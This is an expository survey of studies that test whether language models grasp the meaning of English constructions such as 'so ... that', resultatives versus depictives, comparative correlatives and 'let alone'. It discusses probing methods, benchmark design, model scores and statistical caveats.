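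Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set largely fixed the errors of the models that could use word order. But when McCoy and colleagues held back one kind of example, models could learn a new shortcut. The examples added to BERT's training included passives only where the answer was "not entailment", and BERT then got 0% on passives where the answer was "entailment" (see "Fine-tuning on inference examples").

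Zhou and colleagues make the second sentence of each entailment item by deleting a word from the first, so it contains only words from the first. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that relies on word overlap from one that generally tends to answer "entailment". Distinguishing them would require some items whose two sentences share few words.

### Asking about causes directly

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models failed either to identify causation or to get its direction right, so they asked about each. When asked whether the two clauses were causally related, Llama 2 answered yes for more than 90% of the sentences of every kind, including the epistemic ones, where the correct answer is no. GPT-4 answered yes for 59% of the paired causal excess sentences and correctly answered no for only 15% of the epistemic ones. These two figures add up to 74%. They would add up to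 about 100% for a model whose answers didn't depend on the construction, so GPT-4 did no better than such a model.

The models did somewhat better on the questions about direction. Zhou and colleagues split each sentence into its two parts, such as "I was so happy" and "I cried", and asked which caused which. The models could also answer "uncertain", except in the multiple-choice version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the causal excess sentences from the matched pairs and for the affective sentences.

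| Question | GPT-4, causal excess | GPT-4, affective | Llama 2, causal excess | Llama 2, affective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the main clause cause the "that" clause? | 84 | 9 | 94 | 47 |
| Did the "that" clause cause the main clause? | 40 | 48 | 71 | 82 |
| Which caused the other? (multiple choice) | 55 | 79 | 45 | 78 |

GPT-4's accuracies add up to less than 100% on both yes-or-no questions and to 134% on the multiple-choice question. Llama 2's add up to 141%, 153% and 123%, so it had learned something about the direction of causation, even though it failed the entailment test as badly as the other models. The multiple-choice figures probably include a preference for the first option. The template always listed "the main clause because of the 'that' clause" first, which is the right answer for affective sentences, and all three models did better on those sentences.

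Another version used negation. If something was not so big that it fell over, it presumably didn't fall, whereas someone who was not so happy that she was freed was still freed. Asked whether the event in the "that" clause happened, GPT-4 gave the expected "no" on 2% of the paired causal excess sentences and the expected "yes" on 61% of the affective ones. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards "yes". But such a bias should put the affective score close to 100%, so many of GPT-4's answers may have been "uncertain". For "I was not so happy that I cried", "uncertain" is defensible, because the speaker may have cried about something else.

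They also tested grammar. The prompt showed eight sentences marked "good" or "bad" and then asked for a verdict on a new one. The examples included "The bone chewed the dog", marked "good" because its grammar is correct even though it makes no sense. Sentences of the "big" type are ungrammatical without "so", but GPT-4 labeled them "bad" only 36% of the time, and Llama 2 only 40%. GPT-4 accepted 84% of the sentences that are still grammatical without "so", such as "I was happy that I cried". That is about 20 points higher than its acceptance rate for the ungrammatical ones, a real but weak difference. A model that accepts "It was big that it fell over" can hardly be relied on to notice how removing "so" changes the meaning of "I was so happy that I cried".

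### Probes on the same sentences

Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to test whether the models' internal vectors distinguish the constructions. They used last-layer vectors from Llama 2 and sentence vectors from ada-002, a separate OpenAI model. OpenAI doesn't release the internal vectors of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so a probe can be compared directly with a prompted answer only for Llama 2.

A probe could simply learn that "proud" and "happy" usually go with one label and "certain" with another. To prevent this, they grouped the sentences by adjective and tested the probe only on adjectives absent from its training data. As a baseline, they trained a classifier whose only input was the set of words in each sentence.

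The probe on Llama 2's sentence vectors separated causal excess from affective sentences with 86.5% accuracy, and separated causal excess from epistemic sentences equally well. (A later paper, *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* by Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), gives the exact figures.) With the adjective's vector alone, accuracy fell to about 68%, slightly below the word baseline for causal excess against affective sentences. But the adjective's vector was the best for telling affective from epistemic sentences, at 84.3%. Since the test adjectives were new to the probe, Llama 2 must represent adjectives of feeling as having something in common.

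Llama 2 failed the entailment question, but a probe on its vectors could often tell the constructions apart. This difference makes sense because the probe doesn't have to interpret a question about entailment, and it is trained on labelled examples, which the prompted model doesn't get. McCoy and colleagues argue similarly that BERT had the information it needed for the judge and lawyer examples, since other tests had found that it distinguishes subjects from objects. They think training on MNLI did too little to teach it to use that information in inference.

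A probe may also succeed for reasons unrelated to causation. Zhou and colleagues print four matched pairs in full. In all four causal excess sentences, the *that*-clause has the same subject as the main clause (a man becomes so frustrated that *he* leaves). This is true of only one of the four affective and epistemic sentences paired with them. A probe that checked only whether the subject stays the same would therefore classify seven of the eight sentences correctly without representing any causes. Four pairs are very few, but holding out adjectives does not remove this kind of cue, and the word baseline detects it only in part.

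### The comparative correlative

Earlier work on the comparative correlative found a similar gap between form and meaning. In this pattern ("The more she practised, the better she became"), what the second half describes changes along with what the first half describes. *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of models from 2018 to 2020.

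To test form, they looked for near-identical sentences with and without the construction, which are hard to find. One solution was to reorder the same words. "The harder the two cats fight" can begin a comparative correlative, but "The harder two fight the cats" can't on any likely reading. They trained probes on short sentences and tested them on longer ones. For all the models, the probes easily separated the two kinds from an early layer on. With more varied sentences from the web, the probes still reached 80% or better from the middle layers on.

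The test of meaning used small puzzles with random adjectives. An item might read, "The colder you are, the richer you are. The warmer you are, the poorer you are. Anna is colder than Ben. Therefore, Anna is ___ than Ben." The model had to give "richer" a higher probability than "poorer". World knowledge rarely helps, since people don't usually associate being cold with being rich.

Most of the models scored close to 50%, which is chance. BERT's large version scored 37% when the wrong adjective came later and 67% when the order was reversed, so it mostly favoured the later adjective. DeBERTa's base version favoured particular adjectives. When Weissweiler and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the other adjective became correct, it still picked the same one in 99.7% of cases, and so went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

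They tried to remove these habits by calibration, dividing each adjective's probability by its average probability in similar contexts that lacked the useful information, such as a version in which Anna is ahead of Ben in some unrelated quality. They conclude that even then no model was clearly above chance. That is too strong for the large version of RoBERTa, which after calibration scored between 69% and 78% on the three versions of the puzzle they report, drawn from a pool of 144,800 generated sentences.

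RoBERTa's score isn't good evidence that it grasps the meaning either. A model could fill the blank by finding the earlier "colder" and copying the "richer" that came after it. This requires linking the two words, but not understanding that one quantity rises with the other. *CxMP* (2026), a later benchmark, tests the construction's meaning differently (see "Role swaps and invented words across nine constructions").

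### Constructions that nobody would recognise

In both studies, researchers decided which constructions exist and then checked whether a probe could find them. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, object that this procedure can hardly ever show the chosen constructions to be wrong, because a probe may confirm almost any division into constructions. To demonstrate this, they tested divisions they knew to be false.

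Dunn and Eida took 100 sentences of each of five basic types, such as passives and double-object sentences. All the sentences of a type are instances of one construction. For each sentence, they computed an average vector from Pythia, a small open model. A probe could tell the real types apart, with scores between 0.79 and 0.93 out of 1. They then used a clustering algorithm to split each set of 100 into two groups, and trained a probe to predict which group a sentence was in. The scores for these made-up constructions were higher, between 0.93 and 0.99. They read through the groups and found no grammatical difference between them. For example, a sentence about buying a gatehouse was in one group and a sentence about buying a postcard was in the other.

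A score near 1 was close to guaranteed, because the clustering algorithm formed the groups from the same vectors that the probe then read. The algorithm puts each sentence with the nearer of two centres, which separates the groups with a straight boundary, and this sort of probe is built to find such a boundary. The high scores therefore don't show that Pythia has learned constructions unknown to humans. Labels that people assign by reading for meaning, as Zhou and colleagues did, don't have this circularity.

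In their other experiment, Dunn and Eida invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", gave GPT-4 an example sentence and six others of the same type, and asked for the three that were instances. GPT-4 nearly always picked three. It is harder to judge whether it tended to group the same sentences together. Dunn and Eida report a consistency of 90% to 95% for every name and sentence type, but each of those figures rests on 100 prompts. If the six sentences were drawn at random each time, 100 prompts contain 1,500 pairings, spread over 4,950 possible pairs. Most pairs that appeared at all would have appeared only once, and a pair that appears once is consistent by default, so arbitrary sorting could have scored about as high.

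Even so, the warning about probes is sound. A high score means that two groups of sentences can be separated by their vectors, but the vectors also encode topic, style, length and much else. A probe study needs a decoy, a division of the sentences that is unrelated to the construction but has the same incidental differences. For the "so ... that" sentences, one could divide just the causal excess ones by whether the subject stays the same, or by whether they come from Wikipedia or Amazon. If a probe trained to separate causal excess from affective sentences also separates those groups, it has probably learned the incidental differences. A further test would be to balance those differences in the training data and check whether the 86.5% score holds.

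### Later tests of the same sentences

Rozner and colleagues hid the word "so" in each sentence and measured the probability that the 2019 model RoBERTa gave to "so" in the gap, which required neither probes nor prompts. In "I was ___ happy that I was freed", "very" or "really" would also fit, but in "It was ___ big that it fell over", only "so" works. The probability of "so" should therefore be high in causal excess sentences and lower in the others.

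A single cut-off at 0.78 sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly, or 98%. It had originally misclassified eleven. Rozner and colleagues reread those and decided that three had the wrong label and three were too unclear to keep. "This was so funny that I had to buy another copy", for example, had originally been labelled affective. With the original labels, accuracy is about 96%. Either way, the cut-off did far better than the probes, and it required no training on labelled examples.

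This result is interesting because of sentences like "I was ___ happy that I cried". "Happy" allows either construction, so "very" would also be grammatical. A model that strongly prefers "so" there has learned that crying is more likely to be the result of the happiness than the reason for it. The model may be relying on what usually makes people cry, so plausibility isn't ruled out, but it is at least sensitive to the relation between the two clauses.

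Rozner and colleagues also took 31 sentences with more than one "that", such as "I was so happy that I won that I smiled", and measured which "that" most influenced the model's guess at "so". In all 31, it was the one introducing the result, even in a sentence with five "that" clauses where the result clause was not the last.

Their evidence that RoBERTa also separates affective from epistemic sentences is weaker. They used 26 affective and 14 epistemic sentences, and chose the five of 49 measurements that differed most between the two groups. Some separation was bound to appear, for much the same reason as in Dunn and Eida's clusters.

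Models don't seem to need an enormous amount of text to learn to place "so". In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) ran the test on eight models trained on 10 or 100 million words. Children probably hear fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best model scored 93.5, against 99.4 for the large RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words. The same kind of model trained on 10 million words reached 85.2. Two of the eight scored slightly below chance, so the training method matters as well as the amount of text.

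RoBERTa, a model from 2019, can thus recognise the causal excess construction in sentences where GPT-4 gave the wrong entailment answer more than 90% of the time. However, RoBERTa was tested only on where "so" belongs, while GPT-4 was tested on what follows from the sentence.

Nobody seems to have tested the chat models of 2025 or 2026 on the entailment questions. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2025), in which GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3 did much worse than people on other look-alike constructions (see "Resultatives and depictives"). Current models may do far better. Finding out would take only 222 sentences, but a fair test would need new ones because Zhou and colleagues put theirs online with the labels.

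## Resultatives and depictives

"He hammered the metal flat" and "I bought the apples fresh" have the same word classes in the same order. In the first, a resultative, the metal became flat because he hammered it. In the second, a depictive, the apples were already fresh when the speaker bought them. Deleting "so" distinguishes the "so ... that" constructions, but a similar test doesn't work here because both sentences are still grammatical without the adjective.

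The resultative contributes more meaning than the depictive. In "The jackhammer pounded us deaf", "us" is not what gets pounded, and the verb "pound" has nothing to do with hearing, so the construction supplies both the change and its cause. A depictive adds only that a state held during the action, and the state can belong to the subject, as in "He left the party angry". *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) defines the two similarly but puts them in one category when it sorts test sentences by type.

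A resultative needs an action that could cause the state. Buying doesn't make apples fresh, so readers take "fresh" in "bought the apples fresh" as a depictive. Some sentences allow both readings. "He polished the glasses dry" may mean that the polishing dried them or that he used no water. Readers evidently choose between the constructions partly by what they know about the effects of actions, and a model may do the same.

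### Turning a sentence into a question

*Assessing Language Comprehension in Large Language Models Using Construction Grammar* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 under the new title *Beyond Memorization*, builds a test around pairs like this. The test uses natural language inference, in which a second sentence (the hypothesis) is labeled "neutral" if the first (the premise) neither implies nor contradicts it.

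The premises are real sentences from a corpus sorted by construction. A template then builds the hypothesis out of the premise's own parts. One template for the resultative is:

The [verb]-ing did not cause [object] to become [adjective].

One template turns "He hammered the metal flat" into "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", which contradicts the premise. The template contradicts any resultative premise, so the label of each new item is known in advance. Removing "not" changes the label to "entailment". Another template puts the state before the action. It turns the jackhammer sentence into "We were completely deaf before the jackhammer pounded", which is also a contradiction.

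The first set has 435 items on eight constructions, including caused motion ("I threw the stone across the river"), the "way" construction ("I yawned my way back to the Narrow Neck") and the conative ("sipped at the jug"). *Beyond Memorization* describes these in its abstract as sentences that are less likely to appear in training data, but the first author's web summary of the paper calls them "common constructional exemplars". Each description fits some of the items, since the stone sentence is ordinary English and the yawning one is unusual.

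Each template in this set has the same answer for every resultative premise, so if the set is used alone, a program could learn to reply "contradiction" to "did not cause" without reading the premise.

The second set removes that shortcut. For five of the eight constructions, Scivetti and colleagues searched corpora for sentences that have the construction's form but not its meaning, then put them into the same templates to make 99 items. The table shows six of them, with the answer that would be right if the premise were an instance of the construction.

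| Construction the template targets | Lookalike premise | Hypothesis | Answer for a real instance | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resultative | A famous emperor buried China's scholars alive with their books | Burying caused the scholars to become alive | entailment | contradiction |
| Resultative | I bought the apples fresh | The apples were completely fresh before I bought them | contradiction | entailment |
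| Causative "with" ("filled the room with an aroma") | He hit the lamp with his head | He caused the lamp to contain his head | entailment | contradiction |
| Intransitive motion | He spoke to the workers on the street corner | He changed locations by speaking | entailment | contradiction |
| Caused motion | I introduced her to my boss | She remained in the same place | contradiction | neutral |
| Conative | ... their legs crossed at the ankles ... | Their legs made a crossing motion towards their ankles | entailment | contradiction |

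The answer changes in all six, so a model that gave every lookalike the meaning of the construction it resembles would get all of them wrong. A model that understood the premises would answer both sets correctly.

### The scores

The table gives accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt. The last row shows how often a second team member, given the same instructions as the models, chose the same label as the first.

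| | First set (435 items) | Second set (99 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Human agreement | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Random guessing among the three answers would score about 0.33. The drop of "over 40%" reported in the abstract matches o1, which lost 44 points but was tested on only part of the first set because of its cost. GPT-4o lost 30 points and Llama 3 70B lost 22. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are out of date.

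Ninety-nine items is a small set, but the drop is much too large to be an accident of sampling. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. Here, one hypothesis is that GPT-4o has the same true accuracy on both sets, and the other is that it has a separate accuracy on each, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Its scores correspond to about 383 right answers out of 435 and 57 out of 99, which favours separate accuracies by a factor of roughly 300 million. That factor is somewhat too high because items built from the same template aren't independent, but even a much smaller one would be strong evidence.

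Scivetti and colleagues report that o1 did worse than GPT-4o on the second set, with 46 right answers against 57. But the same calculation gives a Bayes factor of about 0.6, so the data hardly distinguish a difference from no difference, though an item-by-item comparison could be more sensitive. The wording of the prompt matters about as much as the choice between these models. With three solved examples, GPT-4o scored from 0.46 to 0.57 on the second set across seven versions of the instructions.

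### How good the labels are

The human figures measure agreement between the paper's co-authors. Nobody gave the items to people who didn't know what the test was for. The 0.83 for the second set means that two co-authors agreed on 82 of 99 items and chose different answers on the other 17.

A strict reader could defend "neutral" for the apples, since the instructions define it as a hypothesis that may or may not be true given the premise. "I bought the apples fresh" means the apples were fresh when I bought them. Readers infer that they were fresh before then because fruit doesn't become fresher, but the depictive itself doesn't guarantee it. If someone photographed her smiling, she may have started to smile only when the camera came out. "Completely fresh" is also a stronger claim than "fresh". A strict reader could defend "neutral" for the legs crossed at the ankles too, since legs that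 are now crossed must have moved at some point.

The label "contradiction" for "My buying caused the apples to become fresh" also depends on world knowledge. The depictive means that the apples were fresh when I bought them, but it doesn't specify why. We can rule out the hypothesis because we know that buying fruit doesn't make it fresh.

Disputable labels can't account for the whole drop, however. Even if GPT-4o's errors included all 17 items on which the two readers disagreed, it would still have got 25 of the other 82 wrong. Its score on the items where the readers agreed would therefore be at most 70%.

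### Does the more frequent meaning win?

Scivetti and colleagues conclude that models handle a construction's meaning in familiar cases but fail to generalise to infrequent ones. On this account, a model gives the apples sentence a resultative meaning because it has seen more resultatives than depictives with this form.

The error they report for this pair is consistent with the model reading the depictive as a resultative. Given the claim that the apples were completely fresh before the purchase, the model answered "contradiction". That answer is wrong on any reading of the depictive but right for a resultative, whose object lacks the state until the action produces it.

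A single example is weak evidence, though, and the frequencies behind the explanation are assumed, since nobody counted how often the form carries each meaning. Counting would take a lot of work, because the large collections of parsed sentences don't mark the difference. The standard annotation gives "I hammered the metal flat" and "I left the door open" the same structure, which is why Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues (2024), in *UCxn*, propose an extra layer of labels for constructions. Someone would also have to decide which texts to count in. Dunn and Eida raise this problem for usage-based theories in general, asking what population or type of text should provide the baseline for how established a construction is.

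For some of the other pairs, the assumption looks backwards. A phrase with "at" usually gives a place or a time, and the conative in "sipped at the jug" is a specialised use. "With" after a verb and its object very often introduces an instrument, as in "hit the lamp with his head", whereas the sense in "filled the room with an aroma" occurs with a limited group of verbs. If these guesses about English are right, a model that always chose the more frequent meaning would do well on the conative and causative lookalikes, and it would be interesting to know whether models did.

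Frequency also depends on the verb. "Buy" with an object and an adjective is nearly always depictive, as in "buy it new" or "buy them cheap", so a model that tracked what usually follows "buy" would read the apples sentence correctly. The frequency explanation works only if the model ignores the verb and relies on the abstract pattern, which would be odd for a system that is so good at learning how individual words are used.

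The total scores don't fit a simple version of the explanation either. A model that always applied the targeted construction's meaning would score close to zero on items like those in the table, but even GPT-3.5 got 26% right, so the models do this at most some of the time. The wrong answers could show how often. For the buried scholars, a resultative reading would lead a model to answer "entailment", while "neutral" has to come from something else. Scivetti and colleagues released the models' responses, so anyone could count the two kinds of error.

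Another possible explanation is that the hypotheses are strange. People don't write that someone caused a lamp to contain his head. Scivetti and colleagues expected the second set to be harder partly because its hypotheses use rarer phrasings, and the first author, summarizing *Beyond Memorization*, attributes the drop to hypotheses that target "less salient aspects" of the meaning. If so, the models may be failing to handle odd questions, whether or not they understood the premise.

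Changing only the verb would separate these explanations better. For both "He hammered the metal flat" and "He bought the metal flat", one could ask whether the metal was flat beforehand. If a model answers no for the second sentence, as if it were a resultative, the oddness of the question would no longer be a good explanation for the error.

### The "neutral" answer

Accuracy on a three-way task also depends on how readily a model picks each answer. The paper gives the size of each set but not how many items have each label. Of the seven questions about lookalikes that it prints, including the one about buying making apples fresh, five have the label "contradiction". A program that always answered "contradiction" would get 71% of those seven right, which is higher than any model's score on the full set. If the full set has a similar share of contradictions, every model did worse than that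 program would.

For the same reason, a habit of answering "neutral" might explain the drop, but a habit of answering "contradiction" probably can't. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o did worse on the second set, scoring 0.43 instead of 0.58, and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.46. Reasoning may have led both models to the strict view that the premise leaves the hypothesis open. This is a guess, but the released responses could settle it too.

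A further experiment shows that a prompt can easily shift such a habit. Three of the eight constructions have no obvious lookalikes, so Scivetti and colleagues tested them with 740 questions modelled on the comparative-correlative puzzles from the previous section. Each question offered two opposite answers and "not enough information". GPT-4o scored 0.66 and o1 scored 0.64, against human agreement of 0.78. When an added line told the model to choose the third option if information was lacking, it did far better on the unanswerable questions and substantially worse on the answerable ones.

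One of the unanswerable questions describes workers who earn more the more they work, and who "knurdge" more in December than in September. The model concluded that they would earn more in December. The official answer is "not enough information", since "knurdge" is a meaningless word. But a person who read the word in that context might well assume that knurdging was part of the job.

### Solved examples in the prompt

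Scivetti and colleagues also tried putting solved examples before each question. Three examples from the first set raised GPT-4o's score on that set from 0.88 to 0.96, Llama 3 70B's from 0.74 to 0.91 and GPT-3.5's from 0.60 to 0.79. Three examples from SNLI, a general collection of inference questions, made almost no difference. They take this as a sign that their items draw on a kind of semantic knowledge that general inference sets don't test.

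Part of the gain may come simply from reusing answers. If the prompt contains a solved question with the words "did not cause" and the answer "contradiction", the model can give the same answer to the next question with that wording. GPT-3.5 seems to have done something like this. Its score on the first set fell from 0.60 to 0.38 when the prompt included a single similar-looking question with its correct label. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.89 with the same kind of prompt.

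Examples from the first set did not improve scores on the second. With three of them, GPT-4o went from 0.58 to 0.57 and o1 from 0.46 to 0.45. This isn't surprising, since the examples illustrate the meaning that the lookalikes lack. A more useful test would show a model solved depictives before new ones, to see whether it can learn the distinction from a few cases. Training on thousands of such items is a different approach (see "Fine-tuning on inference examples").

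### Hypotheses written by hand

Several members of the same team wanted to avoid the regularity of templates. In *From Form to Function*, Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues (2025) had one person write a hypothesis that each of 500 corpus sentences entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open. The resulting 1,500 items are split equally among the three labels, so always giving the same answer would score a third. The writing took a year. Three other annotators initially agreed with the intended labels on 71% to 80% of the items they checked, and on 89% after a second author reworded the disputed hypotheses.

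On 391 of these items, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with no examples and 0.94 with three examples from the same collection. GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 and 0.83, respectively. At the top setting, GPT-4o scored highest on the resultative, with 0.98.

These results may not be independent support for the first experiment. In their appendix, Scivetti and colleagues report scores for a "freeform" version of their test, and all ten figures are identical to those of Bonial and colleagues, so the two papers are probably describing the same run.

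GPT-4o did equally well on the handwritten and template hypotheses, whereas GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 on the handwritten ones and 0.60 on the templates. The handwritten ones are apparently easier for a weaker model, and an item printed by Bonial and colleagues shows why. The premise has 23 people who "frantically scrambled" to the rear of a submarine, and the hypothesis has them calm. Anyone who knows that frantic people aren't calm can answer "contradiction" without noticing that the sentence describes motion. The resultative items can have the same problem. "I had brushed my hair smooth" entails "I had smooth hair because I brushed it", but brushing usually makes hair smooth, so word meanings and common sense are enough to get the answer.

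Bonial and colleagues suggest that scores on the resultative are high because it is one of the more frequent constructions in English, and they say this explanation needs more study. Their own scores fit it only loosely. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.92 on both "let alone", a rare construction, and caused motion, a common one.

Bonial and colleagues didn't include lookalikes, so a model could score 0.98 on their resultatives by treating every sentence of that form as a resultative. That model would get the apples example wrong. Their result is therefore compatible with the drop on the second set, and only the second set tests whether a model can tell the two constructions apart.

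No one appears to have run a model from 2025 or 2026 on either collection. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, extended the template method to 80,000 sentences. The resultative items in *CxMP* test whether a model can identify which participant changed and which one caused the change, rather than whether anything changed. In June 2026, Bonial, Post and colleagues, in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, studied how models treat unusual combinations of words and constructions (see "Verbs and adjectives that a construction excludes"). The best current models might well get nearly all of the 99 lookalikes right, but it would take some care to find out why, because the items have been public since 2025 and a newer model may have seen them in training, labels included.

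## "Let alone" and world knowledge

"I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that a huge rock is harder to lift than a tiny one. As with some of the resultative questions, a model could get this answer from common sense alone. One experiment on "let alone" tried to avoid the problem by using objects that common sense can't rank, such as an orange crate and a green one. A later experiment kept the rocks and measured how much "let alone" adds to the model's prior expectations.

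### The scale behind the sentence

*Regularity and Idiomaticity in Grammatical Constructions* (Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor 1988) gives the standard analysis. On this account, the sentence about rocks makes two claims, that the speaker couldn't lift a tiny rock and that the speaker couldn't lift a huge one. The claim about the tiny rock comes first because it is stronger, meaning that if it is true, the other must be true too. To understand the sentence, a hearer has to place both rocks on a scale, in this case how hard they are to lift, with the huge rock higher.

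"Let alone" requires a scale as well as a logical entailment. If Fred doesn't have an odd number of books, he can't have seventy-five, yet "Fred doesn't have an odd number of books, let alone seventy-five" sounds wrong. "Fred doesn't have an odd number, let alone seventy-five" would make sense in a lottery where every odd ticket wins a small prize and number 75 wins the big one, because the numbers would then stand for smaller and larger prizes.

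A hearer need not know the scale beforehand, because "let alone" can itself be a source of information about the situation. Fillmore and colleagues point out that if we hear "She didn't get to Berlin, let alone Warsaw", we infer that she was travelling east, and if the cities are swapped, we infer that she was travelling west. A model that handles "let alone" only when it already knows the ranking has learned only part of the construction's meaning.

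"Let alone" also has syntactic limits. It joins matching phrases much as "and" does ("Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid"), but the joined phrases generally can't be moved together. "Shrimp and squid Moishe won't eat" is grammatical, but "Shrimp let alone squid Moishe won't eat" and "It's shrimp let alone squid that Max won't eat" are not. "Let alone" also can't join two full clauses that each have their own auxiliary verb, so "Louis won't eat shrimp let alone Sarah will eat squid" is ungrammatical.

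"Let alone" also usually needs a negative context, in a loose sense of "negative" that includes "barely", "I doubt" and "too tired to". Fillmore and colleagues first treated this as a firm rule, then found real exceptions such as "You've got enough material there for a whole semester, let alone a week". They suggest that the speaker is denying a doubt someone has just expressed, and that for some people the denial is negative enough to allow "let alone".

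### Crates of different colours

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, trained two copies of a small model with 97 million parameters from scratch on 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child hears. "Let alone" occurred fewer than 400 times in the training text.

The test of form uses sets of four sentences. "Max couldn't lift the red box let alone the blue box" becomes ungrammatical without the negation, whereas the same sentence with "and" is grammatical either way. A model passes if removing the negation lowers the score of the "let alone" sentence more than that of the "and" sentence. The score is log probability per word, corrected for how common the individual words are. An item counts as correct only if the model passes with the colours in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

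The models scored 98.6% on the negative context, 96.5% on the "It's ... that" pattern and 88.1% on joining full clauses. Scivetti and colleagues also included two changes that are grammatical with both connectives, such as joining verb phrases. A model should score near 25% on these, and the models scored 31% and 38%.

Each item tested meaning by giving the model a sentence such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses" and comparing two follow-ups, one in which the black pair was more expensive and one in which the red pair was. Colour doesn't indicate price, so only "let alone" indicates which follow-up is correct. Other items used weight, height or distance. The models scored 4.9% on 16,887 of these items.

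That is much worse than guessing. The models had almost no preference between the two follow-ups, so a small bias could decide the result on an item. If a model slightly favours black as the expensive colour whichever colour comes first, it gets one order right and the other wrong, so it always fails the item.

Scivetti and colleagues found a few templates on which the models scored above 25%, and took this as a possible sign of limited knowledge tied to particular words. Some of this success may instead come from a tendency to name the two objects in the same order as the first sentence. That order is correct in six of the ten best templates because the follow-up uses a word like "cheaper", "lighter" or "slower".

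GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 94% on the same items, which shows that they are solvable. But its test was easier, because Scivetti and colleagues gave it a prompt saying that it "must understand the 'let alone' construction" and asking which of two sentences was more likely to be true. They also tested no models between 97 million parameters and the size of GPT-4.1, so models might first learn the meaning anywhere in that very wide range.

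They then retrained the small model on the same text with chosen sentences removed, a method called controlled rearing. One version left out all 2,312 sentences containing "let alone", "much less", "never mind" or "not to mention". Models trained on it still scored 92% to 98% on the three formal limits. When they also removed about 70,000 sentences with "more than" or "less than", the scores were 85% to 92%.

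So a model can pass the form tests without ever having seen the construction. Scivetti and colleagues think it learns from indirect evidence, such as which kinds of phrase the "It's ... that" pattern accepts. The tests also measure only whether a change is less acceptable with "let alone" than with "and". Nearly any change is acceptable with "and", so a model that knows a lot about "and" may do fairly well on them.

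### Measuring what "let alone" adds

A model could fail on the crates because it doesn't know what "let alone" means, or because it roughly knows but can't find any scale for ranking an orange crate against a green one. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new test to distinguish these two explanations, using objects with an obvious ranking.

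The test covers "let alone" and three similar phrases, "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", with about 3,500 sentence pairs for each. The pairs come from 198 templates on four scales: small to large, ugly to beautiful, dim to bright and bad to good. The bad-to-good scale has 112 templates, while the dim-to-bright scale has only two. Some sentences are also a little strained, such as "We couldn't cook a bad meal, let alone a great one", which at first sounds like a boast.

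When it is obvious how the two things rank, a model can get the right answer from world knowledge, so the test has to control for that knowledge. Each item also has a version with "or" in place of "let alone", since "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one" doesn't rank the rocks. To pass, the model must prefer the true follow-up more strongly after "let alone" than after "or".

Write ι for surprisal, S₊ for the sentence with "let alone", T₊ for the plausible follow-up and T₋ for the implausible one. The strength of the model's preference for the plausible follow-up is then

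ΔP(let alone) = ι(T₋ | S₊) − ι(T₊ | S₊)

and ΔP(or) is the same quantity for the twin sentence. The accuracy over k items is the share on which "let alone" gives the larger difference:

Accuracy = (1/k) Σ 1[ΔP(let alone) > ΔP(or)]

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. This table works through one item with invented surprisals.

| Follow-up | After "let alone" | After "or" |
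|---|---|---|
| Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one | 19 bits | 20 bits |
| Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one | 24 bits | 23 bits |
| Difference (ΔP) | 5 bits | 3 bits |

The 3 bits in the right-hand column reflect the model's preference for the true follow-up based on its knowledge of rocks alone. "Let alone" adds 2 bits, for a total of 5, which quadruples the odds in favour of the true follow-up, so the item counts as correct. If the difference after "or" had been 6 bits, the item would count as wrong, even though the model would favour the true follow-up after both "or" and "let alone".

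"Easier" is a more common word than "harder", which could bias the comparison, so Scivetti and colleagues made each word the correct answer equally often. They also balanced the order in which the follow-up mentions the two objects, which controls for the habit that may have helped on the crates. Chance accuracy is 50%.

### Thirty-six models

They tested 36 open models with about 70 million to 13 billion parameters and found that those below roughly 400 million generally scored at chance or worse. Above that size, scores tended to rise with the number of parameters, but very unevenly. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over the four constructions. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder fills in missing words, while a decoder predicts the next one.

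| Model | Parameters | Training text | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 180 billion | 50.9% | 98.4% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Ettin encoder | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 71.9% | 91.9% |
| Ettin decoder | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 56.9% | 96.7% |
| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.5% | 96.3% |
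| Olmo2-13b | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 63.9% | not tested |

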